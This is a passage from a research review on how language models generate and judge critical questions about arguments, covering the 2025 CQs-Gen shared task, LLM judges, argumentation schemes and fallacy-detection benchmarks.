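| Gemma 3 | 0.44 | 0.31 | about 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Claude found matches almost as well as a second person did. The lower figures in the middle column come mostly from a shortage of references. In an earlier version of the study, Calvo Figueras and Agerri reported that Claude and the cosine method each left about 35% of the new questions unmatched. Most of those were not useful, but almost 10% were.

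Fifteen submissions to the competition had each produced three questions per intervention, and adding these to the references raised the average number per intervention to about 69. The cosine method improved steadily as references were added, but the language models stopped improving early. Calvo Figueras and Agerri attribute this to the length of the prompt, since a language model has to read all the references at once, while the cosine method compares a question with one reference at a time.

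The added references are less reliable than the original ones because the competition's organisers labelled only the unmatched questions by hand. The others got their labels from a cosine match. If a match was wrong, the mistaken label is now in the reference collection, and the program can apply it to new questions.

The cosine method labels single questions best but is the worst of the three methods at ranking whole systems. The researchers scored the competition's submissions again with each method, leaving each submission's own questions out of the references. Claude's ranking correlated at 0.86 with the hand-checked one, Gemma's at 0.80, and the cosine method's at 0.69. Calvo Figueras and Agerri report all three.

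In a test without references, Claude, Gemma 3 and Prometheus 2 (a small model trained to grade other models' output) labelled each question directly from the guidelines. None of them got above a kappa of 0.1, barely better than chance. Adding examples, training the models on the task, or asking only whether a question was useful hardly helped. Making the models choose a reason for each label didn't help either, although the same requirement had coincided with a big improvement among people.

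This large difference makes sense because matching is the easier task. To match two questions, a model only has to detect whether the same information would answer both. A person has already decided whether that information matters, and the reference question's label records the decision. To label a question directly, a model has to work out what the speaker is arguing, including the unstated parts, and then judge whether any plausible answer would weaken the argument.

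Prometheus's errors fit this explanation. It labelled 25% of the questions useful when they were invalid, 23.5% useful when they were unhelpful, and 16.1% unhelpful when they were useful. In one debate, Donald Trump said that the best person in Hillary Clinton's campaign was the mainstream media. A model generated a question that took this literally, asking how the media had influenced that "best person". Prometheus labelled the question useful despite the misreading.

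In another debate, Clinton praised her husband's work in the 1990s and pointed out that incomes and jobs had grown. The annotators labelled as useful a question asking how we know that his policies caused the growth, because her remark makes little sense unless they did. Prometheus's evaluation faulted the question because she had never stated a causal link, but it missed that her argument assumed one. Critical questions should often bring such unstated premises to light.

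Prometheus has only 7 billion parameters, and Calvo Figueras and Agerri did not analyse the errors of Claude or Gemma in the same detail. However, Calvo Figueras and colleagues report that several teams in the competition built classifiers to select their best questions and found that these were also too generous, labelling most questions useful. Selecting still improved the teams' results, so a judge that is poor at deciding whether a question is useful may be good enough to pick the better questions from several candidates.

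All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models might label questions much better, but work from 2026 gives some reason for caution. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which covers the related task of asking questions about research papers, found that leading commercial models were weak at predicting how people would rate such questions, so it trained a separate model on human ratings. *CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026), a plan for using critical questions in science teaching, still describes automatic evaluation of these questions as an open research problem and human evaluation as essential.

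### Whose judgement the labels record

Even a judge that agreed perfectly with the benchmark would agree only with the people who labelled it. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much the choice of labellers can matter, using news summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. One model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of the three experts and 0.04 with those of the five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, so they were not answering carelessly. They valued something different from the experts, and larger models' ratings came no closer to theirs.

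Those numbers shouldn't be applied to critical questions, but it is easy to imagine the same problem there. A question is unhelpful if its answer is common knowledge, and a fifteen-year-old may not know what is common knowledge to a fact-checker. The kappa of 0.54 shows that people with similar training can apply the labels fairly consistently, but finding out whether students or voters would find the same questions useful would require asking them. The benchmark already mixes two groups to some extent, because journalists and fact-checkers made the original labels and the competition's organisers made the later ones for unmatched questions.

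### What the label does not decide

Annotators judge only how an answer could affect the argument, and they don't have to find the answer. For example, it is useful to ask whether Dr. Smith is a skin specialist even if Dr. Smith runs the best dermatology clinic in the country. Once your friend tells you this, the argument is stronger. A long list of useful questions is therefore not evidence that an argument is bad.

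Annotators found 66% of the benchmark's questions about the airline comments useful, against 60% for the presidential debates. This difference does not imply that people who write about airline rules argue worse than presidential candidates.

A lack of useful questions also doesn't show that an argument is well reasoned. One of the interventions on which the competing systems did worst was Clinton's closing statement in a debate, which Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe as very emotional and not very clear in its main points. Useful questions are hard to ask when a speaker never commits to a clear claim.

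To judge the argument itself, somebody has to get answers to the critical questions and assess them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a way to do this for moral arguments made by language models. The procedure puts the scheme's critical questions to the model and scores its replies. A model can ask a critical question without knowing the relevant facts, but reaching a verdict can require knowing whether the reply is true, for example whether other dermatologists really do agree with Dr. Smith.

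## Generating critical questions in the 2025 shared task and since

In February 2025, Calvo Figueras and colleagues opened a competition, or shared task, to test how well language models can write critical questions. Every team in a shared task works on the same problem, and the organisers score all the results in the same way. The teams had six weeks to build their systems with the public part of the benchmark. They then received the 34 test interventions, without the reference questions, and had to return exactly three questions for each. Nineteen teams registered and thirteen submitted results.

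A team could submit up to three sets of questions, called runs. A program scored every run by matching its questions to the references, and the organisers then labelled the unmatched questions in each team's best run by hand. The hand labelling moved ELLIS Alicante from sixth place, with 50.0%, to first, ahead of COGNAC, a team from Florida International University that had led with 61.8%. The table shows the final scores of the top four teams and of the better of two baselines, for which the organisers gave a small model a single prompt. *COGNAC at CQs-Gen 2025* (Islam, Erana and Finlayson, 2025) lists the top teams' counts.

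| Team | Models | Score (%) | Useful questions out of 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | GPT-4o | 67.6 | 69 |
| COGNAC | GPT-4o-mini | 62.7 | 64 |
| StateCloud | Qwen2.5, QwQ and DeepSeek R1 | 59.8 | 61 |
| DayDreamer | GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 60 |
| Better baseline | Gemma 2 (9B) | 52.9 | 54 |

### How little separates the teams

ELLIS Alicante, the winner, beat COGNAC by five questions. If each question counts as an independent trial, two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about half the time. COGNAC beat the baseline by ten questions, and a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in six. Only ELLIS Alicante's fifteen-question lead over the baseline passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, with about a 4% chance of a lead that large arising by luck. That 4% is an underestimate, because the luckiest of thirteen teams is likely to come first,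 and because three questions about the same text tend to succeed or fail together.

*DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025* (Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan, 2025) reports that the Edinburgh team submitted the same system twice to see how stable it was. The system produced 57 useful questions in the first run and 51 in the second, a bigger difference than the gap between first and second place in the shared task.

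Scores on the public part of the benchmark did not predict the final ranking. ELLIS Alicante's winning system had scored only 64.4% there, while several teams that finished far behind it had scored around 80%. However, a team's best run on the public part was usually also its best run on the test.

### Inside the winning system

The winning system uses one prompt role to write questions and another to choose among them.

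1. The questioner receives the intervention, a definition of critical questions and a definition of argumentation schemes.
2. It writes eight candidate questions. For four of them, the prompt also names the schemes in the text and gives their definitions and question templates, such as "What exactly did the expert assert?" For the other four, it leaves the schemes out.
3. The judge, whose prompt tells it to be very strict and sceptical, picks the best three. The prompt adds that if several candidates are redundant, their subject must be important, and the judge should keep the most relevant version.

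The system used the scheme labels that human annotators had attached to the benchmark's texts, so it did not have to identify the schemes itself. A system reading an unlabelled speech would have to identify them first, which models still did poorly in 2025.

ELLIS Alicante's winning run in the 2025 shared task used GPT-4o, a large commercial model, as both questioner and judge. The team also submitted a version with two open models small enough to run on a laptop, Llama 3.1 as questioner and Gemma 2 as judge. The abstract of *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* describes a pair of small open models and then reports that the system ranked first, so a reader could easily conclude that the small models won.

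The laptop version's quality is hard to judge. The program originally gave it 36.3%, against 50.0% for the winning run. The organisers later rescored all the runs with a larger set of references, and the laptop version got 48.0%, 52.0% or 61.8%, depending on the matching method. They caution that this rescoring may still undervalue runs whose unmatched questions nobody had read.

The team also used the small models in its experiments. One experiment used 79 interventions from the public part to test whether the schemes were worth including. Llama 3.1 wrote six questions per prompt and Gemma 2 chose three. The figures are percentages of useful questions.

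| Schemes in the prompt | All candidates | The judge's three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| All the text's schemes in one prompt | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Candidates with and without schemes, merged | 54.0 | 62.4 |

The merged set did best, and the team concluded that using schemes for some of the questions is better than using them for all or none. But merging also gave the judge twice as many candidates to choose from. Merging two sets written without schemes would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test. The 62.4% may also be partly due to luck, since a similar setup averaged 57.2% over three runs on the whole public part.

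Before the judge's selection, questions written with schemes were useful slightly less often than questions written without them. Yet 81% of the questions the judge picked from the merged set came from the prompt with schemes. It may have picked the best of them, or it may just have favoured questions that resemble Walton's, since its own prompt contained the same templates.

### Choosing three questions

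The team then compared three ways of picking from eight candidates. Random picks were useful 55.9% of the time, and the judge's picks 59.3%. A perfect selector, which could see each candidate's label, reached 93.5%. The judge achieved less than a tenth of the possible improvement over random selection.

The 93.5% mostly reflects the number of attempts rather than a nearly perfect questioner, since a perfect selector needs only three useful questions out of eight. If each candidate independently had a 56% chance of being useful, such a selector would score about 97%. The 93.5% is also affected by errors in automatic matching. Still, a model that writes useful questions a little more than half the time will usually produce three among eight candidates for a given text, though a selector has to find them.

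Other teams tried to build a better selector. Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025), in *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025*, had two models write three questions each and trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, to rank the six. They trained it on the benchmark's labelled questions and about 67,800 more, written by language models and labelled by the official program. Before the organisers' hand-labelling, this version scored 52.0% on the test, compared with 49.0% for a single model without a classifier and 48.0% for a classifier trained only on the benchmark's labels. The differences are only three or four questions.

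Ramponi, Genoni and Tonelli (2025), in *ARG2ST at CQs-Gen 2025*, found a bigger benefit on the public part. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters averaged 69.0% when it wrote three questions, and 76.2% when it wrote five and a classifier chose three. But they trained the classifier on questions about the same public texts, so much of what it classified was already in its training data. Their best run scored 50.0% on the test, below the Gemma baseline.

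Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2025), in *TriLLaMA at CQs-Gen 2025*, compared a single judge with groups of models for choosing among ten candidate questions for each text. In the debate version, two models argued over which questions were useful, with opening statements, rebuttals and closing statements, and a third model declared a winner. In the deliberation version, three models discussed the questions for up to three rounds and voted. The program scored a single judge with a plain prompt at 53.9%, the debate at 52.0% and the deliberation at 37.3%.

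The debate could make little difference, because on average it and the single judge had 2.6 of their three chosen questions in common. Turkstra and colleagues also found that the models sometimes lost track of the exchange or ignored what their opponent had said. The models tried to discuss all ten questions at once and so said little about any of them. The deliberation's low score is partly an artefact, since 26 of its questions had no match in the references. With the larger reference set it scored between 40% and 48%, still below the others.

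This doesn't rule out debate as a way of judging questions. Turkstra and colleagues suggest having the models discuss one question at a time, which seems a fairer test. A more basic obstacle is that the single judge called 84% of the candidates useful. If judges approve nearly every question, a system has little basis for choosing among them, however many judges it uses. El Baff, Opitz and Diallo (2025), in *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025*, found that it made no difference whether their judge picked, scored or ranked questions.

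### Whether the schemes helped

Calvo Figueras and colleagues point out that three of the four best teams reported benefits from argumentation schemes, but the teams' own papers support Walton's lists less clearly than this suggests.

COGNAC's best run did not use schemes. For each new text, the system found the two most similar interventions in the public part and added them to the prompt, each with three useful questions, an unhelpful one and an invalid one. This scored 83% on the public part, and 81% when descriptions of the schemes were added. Islam and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from adding the descriptions to this setup. In a variant that chose its examples by comparing both texts and questions, the descriptions raised the score from 79% to 82%.

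The COGNAC team gave GPT-4o the labelled questions and the scoring guidelines and asked what distinguished useful questions from the rest. Putting its answers into the prompt produced the system's largest gain, from 62% to 76%, before any examples were added. Some of the advice was doubtful, such as a warning against questions of the form "If... then...?", although the annotators had sometimes labelled such questions useful. The система's score fell from 83% on the public part to 62.7% on the test, which suggests that it had partly learned to write the kind of question that scores well on this benchmark. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not help with unfamiliar arguments.

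DayDreamer relied on schemes the most. Its system first fills in the scheme with material from the text, for example by replacing "E" in "E is an expert" with "Dr. Smith". It then adapts Walton's questions to the completed argument and ranks the results. On the public part, 72.2% of the finished system's questions were useful, compared with 72.0% for GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt.

Zhou and colleagues say that they were mainly trying to avoid bad questions, and the share of unhelpful and invalid ones fell from 17.7% to 11.7%. But the share of unmatched questions rose by about as much, from 10.2% to 16.1%, so the program may simply have failed to recognise more of the system's bad questions. The test results are consistent with this. The organisers read DayDreamer's 19 unmatched test questions and found only three useful.

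Four of the benchmark's scheme labels begin with "ER" and have no definition in Walton's catalogue. For DayDreamer, Zhou and colleagues first used the template of the nearest ordinary scheme, so "ERExpertOpinion" got the template for expert opinion. Most of their invalid questions came from these four schemes. When they removed the substitute templates and let the model work from the text alone, the share of useful questions rose from 68.3% to 72.2%. If even a closely related template lowers the share this much, a system that has to guess the schemes might do better without them.

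Two other teams dropped schemes from their entries. Ramponi and colleagues got their worst results from prompts that mentioned schemes, with every model they tried, perhaps because the prompts did not say which part of the text each scheme applied to. Kanadan and colleagues found that with schemes, the questions became rigid and followed the templates too closely.

These experiments suggest a modest role for schemes. They can supply questions that a model would not otherwise generate, and a selector can discard the poor ones. Requiring every question to follow a scheme brought no clear benefit in any of the experiments and sometimes made the results worse.

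### Useful questions and varied questions

The rigidity that Kanadan and colleagues noticed also shows up in measurements. Calvo Figueras and colleagues measured how varied each team's questions were by dividing the size of the text after file compression by its original size. Repetitive text shrinks more, so more varied questions score higher.

COGNAC had the lowest variety, at 0.287, and DayDreamer the second lowest, at 0.320, although both finished in the top four. Two of COGNAC's three runs described schemes in the prompt, and all of DayDreamer's runs started from Walton's questions. The organisers concluded that schemes make questions more useful but less varied. ELLIS Alicante, which won, had noticed the loss of variety during development, so it used schemes for only half of its candidates. Its variety was 0.373, among the highest.

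Across all the teams, the trade-off between variety and score holds only loosely. Nompt had the most varied questions (0.388) and the worst score in the competition. Questions can vary because they are bad in different ways, so variety helps only if the questions are also useful.

The scoring rule gives no credit for variety, and a system can do well by asking nearly the same thing every time. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested models with a single prompt, about half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two patterns. One was "What evidence does {speaker} provide to support the claim that {claim}?" Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept asking what evidence supported a claim, but it chose the claims better and had the highest average score of the eleven models. Ramponi and colleagues sorted their 102 test questions by type. Of the 24 that asked for evidence, 15 were useful, compared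 with one of the seven that asked about the details of a policy.

Asking for evidence is often right, and it is the last of Walton's six questions about experts. But someone who asks only for evidence will miss other relevant questions, such as whether Dr. Smith is a dermatologist.

### Questions aimed at the wrong person

Calvo Figueras and colleagues examined the six interventions with the lowest scores. In four of them, the systems lost track of who was arguing for what.

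The clearest case is an intervention by Lester Holt, who moderated one of the 2016 presidential debates. Holt questions Donald Trump and states that Trump lied for years. A critical question should test what Holt says, but many systems took Holt's side and wrote further questions for Trump. The same thing often happened with a second Holt intervention in the test set.

A third Holt intervention, which Turkstra and colleagues used as an example in their prompt, shows what the systems should have done. Holt says that Trump has not released his tax returns, and that candidates have released theirs for decades so that voters can learn about debts and conflicts of interest. Asking "Why is Trump hiding his tax returns?" would support Holt's side by putting more pressure on Trump, but it would not test Holt's argument. The example question is how releasing the returns would guarantee that voters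 learned of every conflict, since tax returns may not reveal them all. This exposes an unstated premise in Holt's argument.

Holt's turns may be especially confusing because they are questions, so a model can just continue them. Two of the other low-scoring texts were online comments, each printed with the message it replied to, and systems often questioned the wrong message. In the fourth, a speaker argued that the law protects borrowers more than lenders, and systems often misunderstood which side the speaker was on.

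The team Nompt designed its system to prevent this error. It extracts the schemes, replaces the speakers' names, summarises the main points and then writes questions from the extracted material alone. None of its questions about the two Holt interventions in the test set took Holt's side. But Nompt finished last, with 38.2%, and its approach probably discarded details needed to write good questions.

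This error matters more than its share of the score suggests. An unhelpful question wastes a reader's time, but one that supports the speaker's position makes the argument more persuasive while appearing to scrutinize it.

### Questions that invent the context

The lowest-scoring text is a very short remark by Hillary Clinton, who says she did not support an agreement once its terms had been laid out. She doesn't name the agreement, and many systems made up the missing information.

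Calvo Figueras and colleagues identify the agreement as NAFTA, the trade deal between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The text does not name the agreement, so even expert readers can end up guessing. The remark would fit the Trans-Pacific Partnership at least as well, because Clinton came out against that deal in 2015, just after negotiators had finished it.

A better question would leave the gap open and ask what in the terms changed her mind, or whether she had supported the agreement before she saw them. If a question names the wrong treaty, a reader may remember the false detail after forgetting the question. One of the original reasons for generating questions was that models invent facts when they write counterarguments. Errors like this weaken that reason, because a question asserts less than a counterargument but can still presuppose something false.

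Kanadan and colleagues found that interventions of about a sentence often led to generic questions, because such short texts gave the models little information. The team Tdnguyen reported failures on long texts that covered several topics, and on satire.

### Eleven models with a single prompt

The competition compared whole systems, so its results show little about the models themselves. Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave eleven models the same prompt, without examples, and asked for three questions about each test intervention. In the prompt, they explained what makes a question useless, for example that it would fit many other texts. They ran each model three times, used three automatic methods to match the generated questions against the larger reference set, and counted unmatched questions as not useful.

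The eleven models' average scores ranged from 41.8% to 56.7%. The three commercial models scored highest, with 56.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 54.1% for o4-mini and 53.7% for GPT-4o. The other eight were four pairs of open models.

| Model family | Smaller version (%) | Larger version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama (8B, 70B) | 41.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B, 72B) | 43.5 | 52.0 |
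| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 48.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B, 27B) | 50.1 | 53.4 |

The larger version did better in every pair, but the differences among the larger models are too small to rank them. A different model came first under each of the three matching methods: Qwen2.5-VL with cosine similarity, GPT-4o when Claude did the matching, and Claude when Gemma did. Repeated runs of the same model also varied by several points. Using a very large model may help little. Turkstra and colleagues found that going from 8 to 405 billion parameters raised the score of Llama 3.1's questions on the public part by only 1.3 points.

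These results give a rough estimate of how much ELLIS Alicante's winning procedure helped. By cosine similarity, GPT-4o scored 52.3% with the single prompt and 67.6% as both questioner and judge in the team's system. The real benefit is probably smaller than fifteen points, because the organisers had labelled the winning run's questions by hand, while some useful questions from the single prompt went unmatched and received no credit.

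Zhang, Yang and Lin (2025), in *StateCloud at Critical Questions Generation*, combined the output of several models and came third. According to the organisers, the reasoning models in their tests, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, which work through a problem at length before they answer, produced no larger share of useful questions than ordinary models and many more unmatched ones.

The organisers suspect that some of the unmatched questions were good ones that nobody had thought of before. The hand-labelling offers some support for this, as it added 13 useful questions to StateCloud's total and 18 to ELLIS Alicante's. But only five of the 19 unmatched questions from Ramponi and colleagues, who used Llama 3, were useful. Unmatched questions seem more likely to be useful when they come from some systems than from others, and a program that only matches questions cannot identify those systems.

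### Work since the competition

Every model in the competition and the benchmark dates from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. Newer models may well be better at following who is arguing for what, or at choosing the best of eight questions, and these are the first results worth repeating. Even with newer models, a test of 102 questions will be too small to separate good systems, and the effect of schemes will remain unclear until someone gives the judge equally large sets of candidates.

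HiTZ keeps its public leaderboard open to new systems. The leaderboard counts unmatched questions as invalid, so its scores will understate any improvement that comes from more original questions.

A related task appeared in the 2025 DRAGUN track at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search technology. The track aimed to help readers judge whether online news is trustworthy. In one task, systems wrote critical questions about the news, and in another they searched for evidence and wrote a report on trustworthiness. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Nnolim et al., 2026) describes an entry that filters its questions by meaning and groups similar ones to keep the set varied. Systems in the 2025 shared task only had to write questions, but for news readers the search for answers is probably more valuable.

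*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (September 2026) generates questions from schemes without human labels. A judge model compares a moral argument with thirteen schemes, chosen in advance for their relevance to moral decisions, and selects one. It then rewrites that scheme's questions to refer to the people and actions in the case. Its instructions forbid adding facts that are not in the scenario, the error made with Clinton's remark. If none of the thirteen schemes fits, the judge can choose from about 45 others, but some of these have no critical questions. The method also depends on the judge identifying the right scheme, a step that the 2025 teams could skip.

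The benchmark's texts are all in English. CRITICS, the three-year science-teaching project that Agerri and colleagues presented in September 2026, is meant to generate critical questions in Basque, French, German and Lithuanian. HiTZ coordinates it, with partners in France, Lithuania and Switzerland. Students would answer a science problem, and a model would respond with a grade and feedback, including critical questions about their reasoning. The researchers plan to develop and test this with 500 existing assessments from higher education, each with the students' responses and the teacher's evaluation.

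The project has not yet published results on critical questions. Its questions will have to meet a higher standard than those in the competition. A question about a student's explanation of photosynthesis usually has a known answer, so one that presupposes something false could teach the student a mistake. The researchers can also use the teachers' evaluations to check whether a question picks out the same weakness that the teacher found, which the 2025 benchmark does not allow.

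## Judging arguments by broken rules and answered questions

Asking critical questions about an argument leaves open whether to accept it. Researchers have tried two ways of having language models decide this. Some have a model name the rule of discussion a speaker broke, and others have it answer the argument's critical questions.

### Naming the broken rule

In *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025) tested three OpenAI models on violations of the ten pragma-dialectical rules. They took 43 short examples from a 1987 work by van Eemeren and Grootendorst, which explains what is wrong with each one, and wrote a close variant of every example. For example, "He just says so because he wants to be elected" breaks the freedom rule because it casts suspicion on the opponent's motives. Its variant is "She only agrees with that because she wants to win their approval."

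An answer counted as right only if the model correctly named the broken rule and correctly explained the violation. The table shows the share of the 86 cases each model got right.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of rules | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| The ten rules with definitions | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| One worked example | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

When the prompt didn't list the ten pragma-dialectical rules, a model had to recall their names, which probably explains GPT-4o's very low score. GPT-4o got no case right for eight of the rules, and its overall score tripled once the prompt listed all ten.

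With the list, GPT-4's overall score fell slightly, but its results on individual rules changed a lot in both directions. It went from recognising no violations of the standpoint rule or the validity rule to recognising about 60% or more of each, while its score on the argument scheme rule fell from 0.71 to zero. Given the list, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classified every violation of the argument scheme rule under the standpoint rule or the validity rule.

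A model could easily confuse the scheme rule with the validity rule, because the choice between them depends on whether the speaker presents the reasoning as logically conclusive, which is rarely clear from a single sentence. The models also tended to confuse the unexpressed premise rule with the standpoint rule. Exaggerating someone's unstated premise is a special case of the straw man, and the models usually classified any straw man under the standpoint rule.

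### Worked examples that give the answer away

Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz conclude from GPT-4o's score of 0.86 that compiling textbook explanations is worthwhile. Their sample prompt suggests a less encouraging reason for the score, which is that the worked example breaks the same rule as the test case. The example is "This choice will impact your future prospects within the company", with the explanation that putting pressure on an opponent breaks the freedom rule. The model then has to judge "You'll have to face the consequences for our personal relationship", which is also a threat. The description of a later experiment confirms that the researchers chose the example to match the rule that the test case broke.

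A model could therefore name the right rule every time by copying it. GPT-4o's score shows that it can usually adapt an explanation to a very similar case, but is weak evidence that it could find the broken rule by itself. Whoever chooses the example must already know which rule was broken. A prompt with one worked example for each of the ten rules would be a fairer test.

### One fallacy name, several rules

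The same researchers also used LOGIC, a collection of 13 types of fallacies taken mainly from student quiz websites. They first had to translate the types into broken rules, which they could do for only six.

The name *ad populum*, or appeal to the crowd, doesn't alone settle which rule a speaker broke, because it covers violations of two different rules. A speaker who says "Everybody says so, so it must be true" gives a reason, but the popularity of a claim is a poor reason to think it true, so the speaker breaks the argument scheme rule. A speaker who asks "You do want your children to be safe in your own neighbourhood, don't you?" plays on the audience's feelings without giving a reason, which breaks the relevance rule.

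Even the translations that Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz kept are open to dispute. They assign all appeals to emotion to the freedom rule, including "If you love your family, you'll buy this new stealth security system." That appeal works much like the sentence about the neighbourhood, so "relevance" would be a defensible answer, but a model that gave it would get no credit.

The models did badly on the LOGIC arguments, with scores of 0.23 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 0.29 for GPT-4. On personal attacks, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored only 0.02. The researchers suggest that these attacks are subtler than the textbook ones, and one of them is fairly mild: "Students who want cell phones in school have no idea what they're talking about." But each prompt contained two worked examples, again chosen to match the right rule, so a model could have copied the rule's name from them. The low scores may therefore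 reflect poor explanations, which the study doesn't score separately. The study also gives the number of LOGIC arguments as 300 in the text and 197 in a table whose rows add up to 167. The exact scores are therefore hard to trust, though the drop from the textbook cases is large.

### When theory in the prompt helps

Other researchers have used LOGIC with its own 13 labels, which avoids the translation into rules. Giving models definitions of the fallacies hardly helps with this task. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) found that GPT-4 chose the right label 40% of the time with or without them. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) reports higher scores for newer models but a similarly small effect. Definitions raised GPT-4o from 62.7% to 65.0%, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, from 61.7% to 62.1%. Models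 have presumably read many such definitions in training.

Jeong and colleagues had more success with prompts about the particular argument.

1. A model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal.
2. It turns each of these into a question. For "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks", the question about the goal is what the text reveals about the speaker's attitude towards girls.
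3. The model that classifies the fallacy tries each question separately, and the program records how confident it is in its best label.
4. The final prompt contains all three questions, ranked by that confidence.

This raised GPT-4's accuracy on LOGIC from 40% to 49%. Explanations helped most and counterarguments least, perhaps because a counterargument can attack the conclusion without addressing the reasoning, which is where the fallacy is. The gains on three of the other four collections were much larger, including a rise from 36% to 86% on texts about Covid-19. However, the reported accuracies on those texts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests a test set of only about 14 items.

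Papadopulos and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to explain why each labelled training example was a fallacy, then used o4-mini to condense the examples and explanations into a few patterns for each type of fallacy. One pattern for *ad populum* is that X must be true because many people believe it. With the patterns in the prompt, GPT-4o reached 73.2% and o4-mini 72.2%. The best result was 74.2%, for o4-mini when the prompt also included similar examples and their explanations.

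Part of this gain probably comes from learning how LOGIC uses its labels. Its "intentional fallacy" class includes shifting the burden of proof and moving the goalposts, which the name does not suggest. The LOGIC patterns did not help on American election debates, where o4-mini scored 67.3% without them and 65.5% with them. Patterns taken from the debates raised the score to 74.1%. The score without patterns was only slightly better than a program would get by always answering "emotional language", which was the correct label for 62.5% of the debate test set.

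Many of the remaining errors occur where more than one label is plausible. In one LOGIC example, a doctor defends a drug by saying that it has long been standard practice in the department, which has been satisfied with the results. The reference label is irrelevant authority, but o4-mini chose *ad populum* first and irrelevant authority second. Over the whole test, its first choice was right 66.7% of the time, and the right label was among its first five choices 88.5% of the time. Ajjour and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Llama 3.3 labelled an appeal to emotion as a false dilemma because the speaker had presented two extreme options.

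Splitting the task into steps has had mixed results. *Follow My Lead* (2025) reports substantial improvements from turning each fallacy's description into a series of yes-or-no questions. But when Papadopulos and colleagues had models work out an argument's logical form before matching it to a pattern, accuracy was usually lower than with matching alone, falling from 71.5% to 62.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Heinrich and colleagues' decision tree for schemes failed at a similar point, where the model had to judge an unstated conclusion. Steps seem to help when a model can check each one against the text, and to hurt when an early step depends on something the speaker left out.

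In these experiments, theory helped most when it supplied information the model lacked, such as the names of the ten rules or the meaning of an odd label. It caused confusion when it added overlapping categories and the text gave too little context to tell them apart.

### Sound arguments that look like fallacies

Every argument in LOGIC and all 86 textbook cases are fallacies, but a model that judges real discussions also has to accept good arguments. For example, citing a climatologist about the climate and citing a talk-show host about it are both arguments from expert opinion, but only the first is usually reasonable.

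Benchmarks for detecting fallacies usually include non-fallacious texts, but Singh and colleagues found that these are too easy. They sampled 183 texts labelled "valid" or "none" from four benchmarks, and only three were sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. The rest included off-topic remarks, bare opinions and arguments of unrelated kinds.

The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments. For each fallacy in a collection of news comments, it wrote a sound argument on the same topic that used the same scheme but gave a good answer to the critical question the fallacy fails. A small classifier trained on the collection wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless comments as fallacies, and 58.9% of the sound arguments. Three annotators checked a sample of 72 generated arguments, including some from a second collection, and confirmed that 67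 were sound. The classifier also made this mistake on text written by people. Among the harmless texts in existing benchmarks, the annotators confirmed 13 sound arguments that used a fallacy's scheme, and the classifier flagged seven of them.

Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, did better but still wrongly flagged 37.6% of the sound arguments, compared with 24.1% of the ordinary comments. It answered without reasoning step by step, so it may be able to do better. The wording of the task also made a large difference. When the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it contained, Claude flagged the sound arguments less often than the ordinary comments. A list of fallacy names may lead a model to pick the name that fits the argument's scheme without checking whether the speaker has misused that scheme.

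Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* competition separates deciding whether an argument is fallacious from naming the type of a known fallacy. The organisers also chose harmless arguments that resemble fallacies. Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged 26.2% of them, a smaller share than of the purpose-written ones, perhaps because an argument can resemble a fallacy without sharing its scheme.

Reasoning models may have a different bias. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that they favour the rules of formal logic even when this leads to conclusions people find unacceptable, and that extra instructions only partly correct this. Arguments from expert opinion are formally invalid even when they are good, so a strict logician would reject the good ones along with the bad.

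### Answering the critical questions

Whether an appeal to an expert is sound or fallacious depends on the answers to its critical questions. In *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025) built a system to answer these questions.

1. A classifier identifies the argument's scheme.
2. The system looks up the critical questions for that scheme.
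3. A second model answers each question yes or no, using background evidence if there is any.
4. If any answer counts against the argument, the system marks it as potential misinformation and shows the user the question responsible.

The researchers use the example of someone arguing by analogy that owning a gun should require training and a background check because driving a car requires a licence and adherence to safety rules. One critical question is whether differences between the two cases weaken the comparison. The researchers answer yes, because owning a gun differs significantly from driving, and they therefore consider the argument potential misinformation.

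That verdict seems too harsh. Any two cases differ, and the argument about guns is an ordinary political argument. An unanswered critical question suspends an argument, as Walton says, but it doesn't show that anyone has misled anybody. The question is more useful to a reader than the warning, because the reader can decide how much the difference matters.

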